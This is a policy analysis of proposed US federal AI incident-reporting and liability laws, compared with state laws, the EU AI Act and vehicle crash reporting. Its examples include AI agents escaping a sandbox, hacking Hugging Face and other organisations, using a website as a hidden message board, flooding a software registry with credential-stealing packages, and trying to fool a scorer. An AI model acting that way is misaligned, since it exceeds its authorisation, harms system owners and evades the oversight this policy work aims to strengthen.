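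Whether the trade is worthwhile therefore depends on which protection Congress grants. Keeping the report itself out of court is worth doing because it gives lawyers less reason to strip out the analysis and does little harm to victims, who can still get the underlying records. Generally barring regulators from using the report does much more harm, because the public loses some of the benefit of what the government has learned. Congress should drop that bar or have it block only penalties for unintentional breaches that the company promptly reports and stops. Under the narrower bar, OpenAI would have lost its protection if it had reported the June alert and then let the test continue without fixing the problem.

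### Liability as the alternative

Hawley and Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would rely on the threat of punishment. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, says the bill has already been introduced, but the news release carried by Targeted News Service on 1 October only announced it. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, senators from both parties argued at Hawley's hearing that liability would give companies more reason to prevent such attacks.

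The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, according to the Chinese-language report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Operators would face civil and criminal liability if they knew their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

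Existing law is poorly suited to what happened to Hugging Face. Prosecutors must show that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break in. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not rely on the current hacking law. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer, disagreed in part, arguing that after several such incidents a developer can no longer plausibly say it did not know what its agents might do.

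Civil cases are easier because they do not always require proof of intent. Roll Call reported that Ohm told senators state tort law, which covers negligence and other private wrongs, could already apply. He recommended strict liability for serious physical injuries and deaths, under which a victim would not have to prove carelessness, according to LaCasse. A careful developer would then have less reason to hide how an incident happened, because its liability would no longer depend on the explanation.

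The Trump administration also favours liability, though under existing law. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks think liability would work better than new rules. The administration has also demanded immediate disclosure and threatened unspecified consequences for delay. This leaves companies badly placed, because whatever they disclose can become evidence against them and no statute limits how anyone may use it.

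Liability and protected reporting can coexist, as they do in aviation. Crash victims can sue an airline, but they cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's final report on the accident as evidence. They have to prove their case from the wreckage, records and witnesses. Lori Trahan, co-lead of the FRONTIER Act, appears to see room for both liability and protected reporting in AI. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

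Other bills would protect companies more. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed shielding developers from some civil suits if they published their models' design specifications, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Shield AI Developers From Civil Liability* (2025). Her bill would protect a company from certain claims over the harm, whereas Moran's protects only what the company writes about it. A victim with good evidence would be much better off under Moran's bill.

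Moran's bill and the Hawley–Murphy proposal would conflict mainly over evidence of what a developer knew. Suppose a company reports in June that its new model can break into hospital networks, as category (C) of Moran's bill would require, and in September one of its agents does so. The June report would be ideal evidence that the company knew of the danger, but the hospital could not use it in a lawsuit. The hospital could still demand the test results behind the report, since the company did not create them solely for the filing. This would take more work and money, but the hospital would probably still have a case.

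Criminal liability for executives is harder to combine with candid reporting. The people who decide what goes into a report would be the ones at risk of prison, and Moran's bill protects only their company. They would probably hire their own lawyers and say as little as possible. If Congress wants both laws, it should bar prosecutors from using a truthful report against the individuals who prepared it. Prosecutors should still be able to charge anyone who falsifies a report or destroys the logs.

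## Whether a legal duty produces better information than voluntary disclosure

A federal mandate would be worth having only if companies leave important incidents out of their voluntary disclosures, a legal duty would get them to report those incidents, officials could use the reports, and the benefits would exceed the costs. The events of 2026 leave little doubt that companies omit important incidents, but they give less reason to think existing laws solve the problem. California's reporting law did not cover the Hugging Face attack. The European Union's law led to a report on that attack but apparently not on two other incidents involving OpenAI's agents. The best evidence that a duty can work comes from American rules on reporting crashes involving automated vehicles.

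### What companies disclosed and what others found

| Event | Who first made it public | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased OpenAI model escapes its sandbox and posts to GitHub, a code-sharing site | OpenAI, 20 July | Paused the model and disclosed the escape |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face, 16 July | OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July |
| Break-ins at three organisations by Anthropic's models, from April | Anthropic, July | Searched further and disclosed a fourth incident |
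| OpenAI's agents use an abandoned German website as a message board, May | Researchers and Reuters, 4 September | OpenAI had not disclosed it |
| OpenAI's agents flood RubyGems, a public software registry, May | Researchers, 11 September | OpenAI disputed part of the account |
| Visa applications and the false police tip | Anthropic, October | Notified the government and the police itself |

OpenAI and Anthropic deserve credit for the events they were the first to make public. OpenAI could probably have kept quiet about the GitHub post, and Anthropic about most of its break-ins, because the victims had not complained publicly. According to Hoefer, Anthropic also told the government about the visa applications without being asked. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI published further cases of unexpected behaviour by its models in mid-September,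 along with a new internal framework for reporting incidents faster.

The German website and RubyGems incidents both happened in May, but the public learned of them four months later, from outsiders. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch 2026) says OpenAI's agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information. It could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. An official with access to the logs could probably settle that disagreement in a few days, but without a reporting duty, readers have to choose between the researchers' account and the company's.

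Neither case proves that OpenAI hid something it considered serious. A company may fail to disclose an event because it never noticed it, thought it minor, or preferred to keep quiet. A law has to treat these differently, with better monitoring for unnoticed events, a clear definition of a reportable incident for events that staff thought minor, and penalties mainly for deliberate silence.

The table also makes voluntary disclosure look more complete than it is, because it can include only events that somebody revealed. When KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* appeared in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have publicly disclosed containment failures. Meta has since disclosed unauthorised access by its own agents, so its silence in July was poor evidence that nothing had happened.

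One disclosure also tends to prompt another, as OpenAI's seems to have prompted Anthropic to search its records. This favours openness, but the sequence began with Hugging Face, a victim that happened to detect the intrusion and was willing to disclose it.

Companies also share some information privately. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. It found that the details of how they use the agreement are unclear. Such an exchange may help engineers fix a shared flaw, but it does not give Congress any information.

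### The duties already in force

Three states (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026) and the European Union have enacted duties to report serious AI incidents.

| Law | Status | What developers must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Theft of model weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer that materially increases such a risk | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, in the 24-hour cases |
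| New York, RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 | California's definition | 72 hours | An office of the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Enacted in 2026 | Closely follows California's definition | 72 hours | The state emergency management agency, which administers the law |
| European Union, AI Act, Article 55 | Applies to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights. The Commission adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The EU's AI Office |

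California is the clearest case of a legal duty failing to produce better information. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The attack injured nobody and fell far below the catastrophic threshold. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

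Another reason, according to KQED, is that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But that exclusion applies only to the category on deception, so the injury requirement is the main reason. The computing threshold might also have exempted the attack from reporting. SB 53 requires reports only on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Institute for Law & AI points out that public data do not confirm that the prototype behind most of the attack exceeded that threshold.

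California's legislators chose the injury requirement. In September 2025 they narrowed several of SB 53's incident categories to events that actually cause harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The result in California is therefore better evidence about SB 53's definition of an incident than about legal duties in general.

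The New York and Illinois laws would not have required a report either. Both set a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but it applies only to reportable events. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that New York's final text adopts California's definition, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes Illinois's law as also requiring actual harm.

The number of reports California has received is not public. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of official reports, lists the first yearly summary as due on 1 January 2027 and shows nothing filed yet. The summary will combine incidents and leave out names. If it records no incidents, readers will not be able to tell whether none occurred, the definition was too narrow or companies ignored the law.

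### Reports to the European Union

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, although the office knew about it and was in contact with the company. According to Euractiv, OpenAI had not reported the incident involving the German website either. Herbosch also cites a June breach of an Australian government health portal. OpenAI has not said whether it filed a report on that breach.

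Accounts of the German case conflict. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes another spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, as saying the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. He may have meant the report on Hugging Face, which would be consistent with Euractiv's account.

The gaps exist partly because legislators wrote the AI Act's definition of a serious incident for AI systems, meaning models set up for a particular use, rather than for models themselves. Of the harms it lists, only "serious harm to property" plausibly fits the Hugging Face attack, and lawyers usually read "property" there as physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice that OpenAI signed both add serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, but neither binds a court. Their examples, such as a model copying its own weights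 out of a secure environment, suggest that the model can be the attacker as well as the target, but neither document makes this explicit.

A second difficulty is that the Act mainly covers models on the EU market, which OpenAI's prototype never reached. GPT-5.6 Sol went on sale on 9 July, and Herbosch argues that its involvement brought the whole incident, including the prototype's role, within the Act. An attack by unreleased models alone might not be reportable. This is a serious weakness because the most capable models are usually unreleased.

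The signatories' code sets firmer deadlines than the Act. The first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Updates are due at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident. High-risk AI systems, such as those used in medical devices or hiring, have separate graduated deadlines under Article 73. A 2026 amendment sends some of those reports to the AI Office instead of national authorities, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

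OpenAI had already publicly acknowledged the July attack, so the AI Office may have learned little from the company's European filing. The office's later information requests were more useful. In October the Commission announced that the office had sent them to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Casar had reached much the same view of the replies he received, but the AI Office, unlike him, can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an incomplete or misleading answer.

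Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that lawyers still dispute whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Either company could therefore challenge a fine. The AI Office had no enforcement powers until August, so the May incidents are a poor test of how companies behave when they risk a penalty. By mid-September, the earlier lack of enforcement powers was a weaker excuse in the RubyGems case.

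No AI reporting law is publicly known to have uncovered an incident that the developer, a victim or a researcher had not already revealed, though confidential filings could contain such cases. The public evidence supports only the limited claim that a reporting duty backed by enforcement powers helps officials ask better questions about incidents they have already heard of.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

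Crash reporting for vehicles with automated features is a better test. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered carmakers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems, such as those in Waymo's driverless taxis, or driver-assistance systems that steer and brake while a person supervises, such as Tesla's Autopilot. Until then the agency had learned of many such crashes from news reports and complaints.

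The order applies if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. A company does not have to decide whether the system was at fault, which is the judgement it has most reason to get wrong. Under the original terms, companies had to report a crash to NHTSA within a day of learning of it if it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, struck a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag or required a tow truck. They had to update the report after ten days. Operators of automated driving systems also had to report less serious crashes monthly.

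The first data release, in June 2022, covered a little over ten months. It listed 392 crashes with driver-assistance systems in use and 130 with automated driving systems. Many had never made the news. NHTSA has since opened defect investigations after seeing patterns across reports. Scattered press stories would rarely have shown those patterns.

The numbers are easy to misread, though. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 driver-assistance crashes, partly because its cars send data back automatically. A maker whose cars don't do this may hear of a crash only if a customer complains, so the company with the best monitoring can look the most dangerous. NHTSA also warned that some reports were incomplete or duplicated, and that the data did not include the miles each company's vehicles had driven, so nobody could calculate crash rates. Companies often marked their crash descriptions as confidential,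 and NHTSA removed those from the public files.

AI incident reports would have the same problem, because a developer that searches its transcripts, as Anthropic did, will have more to report than one that does not. Any published incident count should come with a measure of how much the company's agents ran and how much of that activity the company reviewed.

The order has also led to penalties for false or incomplete reports. In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty. In a criminal case, it also admitted filing a false report and paid another $500,000. Without a duty to report, the omission might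 have been only misleading publicity. The use restrictions in Moran's bill could have made the criminal case harder to bring.

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into why Tesla had submitted many crash reports months late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection. The legal deadline did not prevent the delay, but it gave the agency a reason to investigate it.

NHTSA has changed the order several times without new legislation. The amendment that took effect in June 2025 gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. It also stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes in which the only sign of severity was that a vehicle was towed. An agency that can adjust its rules can correct mistakes quickly, but it can also loosen the rules when an administration wants less regulation.

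Crashes are easier to detect than most failures by AI agents because they leave wreckage and usually witnesses, while an agent's escape may leave only a log entry that nobody reads. The comparison still supports an objective reporting trigger, such as "the agent gained access to a system whose owner had not authorised it". This trigger would work much like the 30-second rule, and it would have covered the attack on Hugging Face without any argument about catastrophic risk.

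### What officials can do with a report

A legal duty can also produce poor reports. SB 53, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, requires a report to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, whether it involved a model in internal use, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Amending the report later is optional. OpenAI could have met those requirements for the Hugging Face attack in one page, while its voluntary technical report was 37 pages long. If the law had covered the attack and OpenAI had reported only what was required, California would have learned less from that filing than the public learned from the report on OpenAI's website.

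The Institute for Law & AI also observes that SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services order a technical investigation or a follow-up report. The office may send reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but not to another developer whose systems have the same flaw. If its officials learned that agents were escaping through a common package service, the law would give them no authority to warn the companies that use it. The institute recommends powers to compel records, examine systems with outside experts and send confidential alerts.

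In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) regard SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy while experts still disagree about the risks. They too conclude that California must make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents, and they list the triage of incident reports among the choices the state has to make at the start. A federal office would also need a way to tell urgent reports from routine ones. Without it, a 72-hour deadline would mean that the delay happens at the government instead of the company.

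Staff and money are probably the smaller obstacle. Only a few developers train frontier models, whereas the 2022 law on cyberattacks against infrastructure covers a huge range of companies. An office that received perhaps a few hundred grouped reports a year could make a good start with a dozen engineers who can read logs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, went further in March 2024 and proposed an independent agency to investigate the root causes of significant AI incidents.

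Government can plausibly analyse the information it receives, but this is largely untested for AI. NHTSA did it with crash reports because it already had investigators and powers to demand more information. The AI Office has begun to do the same and has sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is not yet clear how much it can learn from their answers. California has a channel for receiving reports but lacks most of the powers to demand more information.

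### Objections to a mandate

Trade groups have mainly objected to the burden. In September 2025, Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* quoted Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association as saying California's "vague disclosure and reporting mandates create a new layer of operational burdens". NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, urged New York's governor to veto that state's bill. The complaint about vagueness has merit. Filling in a form takes little time, but a company may spend days with its lawyers deciding whether an event "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Triggers based on observable events would cut most of that time.

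The argument that reporting is too burdensome has lost some force within the industry. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen the law. OpenAI has an interest in binding its competitors to disclosures it already makes, and in being seen to ask, but it would not have made the request if it considered reporting ruinous.

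Over-reporting is a more practical worry, and grouping minor events by pattern deals with much of it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving agents, suggests standard reports with broad categories instead of free text, which would also protect privacy. Such reports would work for counting incidents but would work badly for a serious one, because investigators need the explanation. METR needed the agents' own words to establish that they were trying to fool a scorer, which no list of categories written in advance would have included.

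Duplicate filings are already a burden. An incident like the Hugging Face attack could soon require reports to California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, and through whatever process the White House designs. Each form requires slightly different facts, and the deadlines range from a day to about two weeks. Engineers are busiest in the first days after a discovery, so a common form that a company completes once and sends to every recipient would be an improvement. It would also let officials in different places compare the reports they receive.

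A store of incident reports would attract thieves, particularly if it described weaknesses that companies had not yet fixed. Fear of losing trade secrets can also lead to under-reporting. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites as an example the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no system for verifying compliance. Confidentiality rules help with lawyers and competitors but not with hackers. The agency can better protect against theft by collecting less. A first report can identify the kind of flaw an agent used without giving the working method, and the logs can stay at the company, where inspectors can read them.

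Definitions that Congress writes into a statute may soon go out of date. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California can tolerate this because its legislature passes hundreds of substantive bills a year, while Congress can take years to pass a change that everyone supports. The advocacy group would let an agency adjust which developers, models and incidents a federal law covers. Moran's bill does this by letting the Secretary add categories, but the FRONTIER Act mostly does not. The risk of outdated definitions is a sound reason to give an agency rulemaking power, but not a reason to reject a reporting duty.

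### Voluntary reporting as an alternative

Before 2026, some of the people who most wanted incident reporting wanted it to be voluntary. In *Message Incoming*, a June 2024 proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues asked Congress to create a national hub for AI incidents, most likely at NIST. They chose NIST partly because it sets standards and does not punish anyone. Companies, researchers and members of the public would report incidents voluntarily, and the form would require as little information as possible. Contributors could hide their names from everyone except the hub's staff. Those who agreed to share redacted versions of their reports would get fuller or earlier access to other people's reports.

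They expected the hub to cost between $10 million and $25 million a year, and noted that the mandatory programme under the 2022 infrastructure law had received $73.9 million for 2024. They thought companies would take part to gain public trust and the goodwill of enforcement agencies.

The events of 2026 partly support this. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a lot without being legally required to, and both gained some credit for it. But by the same reasoning, a company would say little about an embarrassing event that no outsider has noticed, and the German website and RubyGems cases are at least consistent with that. The exchange of data is still a good idea because it gives a company something useful in return for a report, which neither House bill does.

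A mandate and a voluntary channel can operate side by side. A legal duty suits events with a clear trigger, such as an agent entering someone else's system. Near misses are harder to define, and penalties for failing to report them would mostly fall on companies that keep good records. For near misses, encouragement of the kind GovAI recommends in *Improving frontier AI incident reporting regimes* works better. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes reporting systems as open to users, victims and anyone else with knowledge of an incident. Under such a system, Hugging Face and the RubyGems researchers would have been the first to file, and an official could have compared their reports with the developer's instead of relying on either side alone.

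On the evidence so far, a well-drafted duty is worth the burden it imposes. That burden falls mainly on a few very large companies, and in 2026 those companies did not report several events that they should have reported. A duty drafted like SB 53 would be worth much less, because firms would have to check incidents against a definition that almost nothing meets, and members of Congress could wrongly believe that they had dealt with the problem.

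### One national rule or a federal minimum

Preemption of state law has been the most disputed part of the federal proposals. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan tried a narrower version in a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have placed a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft within hours. The FRONTIER Act later developed from this draft.

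The sponsors argue for a single national rule because advanced systems are built in one state and used in all of them. "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough," they wrote. A single rule would also spare companies from learning several definitions and deadlines, though this matters less for reporting because the three state laws share most of their wording. A developer that can comply with one has done most of the work needed to comply with the others.

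The White House also wants one national rule. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and called for federal legislation to override them. His administration has since demanded that developers disclose incidents immediately, but no federal statute exists to replace the state duties it wants to remove.

State officials respond that they acted because Congress had not. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed in September, says that California acted "in the face of inaction by Congress". It asks officials to recommend changes to state law, including a new definition of a critical safety incident that covers loss of control. On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the state's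 next steps on mandatory standards and oversight.

Industry is divided, sometimes even within a single company. Trade groups fought the state bills, while OpenAI, according to a blog post by Goryachev, described its request to California as "reverse federalism", in which state law fills the role of a federal statute until one exists. OpenAI has also called for common global standards on incident reporting. Members of Congress do not divide neatly by party. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, told Mission Local that he did not regret opposing SB 1047 because he considers federal regulation the better approach.

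*Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the FRONTIER Act limits preemption to three specific functions, a retreat from the June draft's blanket approach. On incident reporting, replacing today's state laws with the July text would lose little and might gain something. The federal deadline of 72 hours is much shorter than California's 15 days, and the federal trigger for loss of control does not require a death or an injury. The loss would come later, because California is already rewriting its definition in response to the Hugging Face attack, and federal preemption could stop the new version from taking effect while the federal definition stayed the same.

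A federal minimum would avoid this. Every developer would have to file the national report, and a state could require more. SB 53 already has a way to prevent double filing. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law whose reporting rules are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and a developer that declares it will follow that law counts as complying with California's. If it then breaks the federal rule, it also breaks California's. New York and Illinois could adopt the same clause. Companies could then file once, and states could still act if Congress let the federal definition become outdated.

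The drawback of not preempting state laws is that a state could still set its own rules, and a company might one day face conflicting demands from two states. With three similar laws this risk is small, and Congress could deal with a conflict when one arose. Preemption may nevertheless be needed to win enough votes. If so, Congress should displace state reporting duties only once the federal reporting channel is working. If preemption began on enactment, developers could have no one to report to during the FRONTIER Act's 180-day set-up period. Congress should also set an expiry date for preemption, as the June draft did, so that members have to review the results before renewing it.
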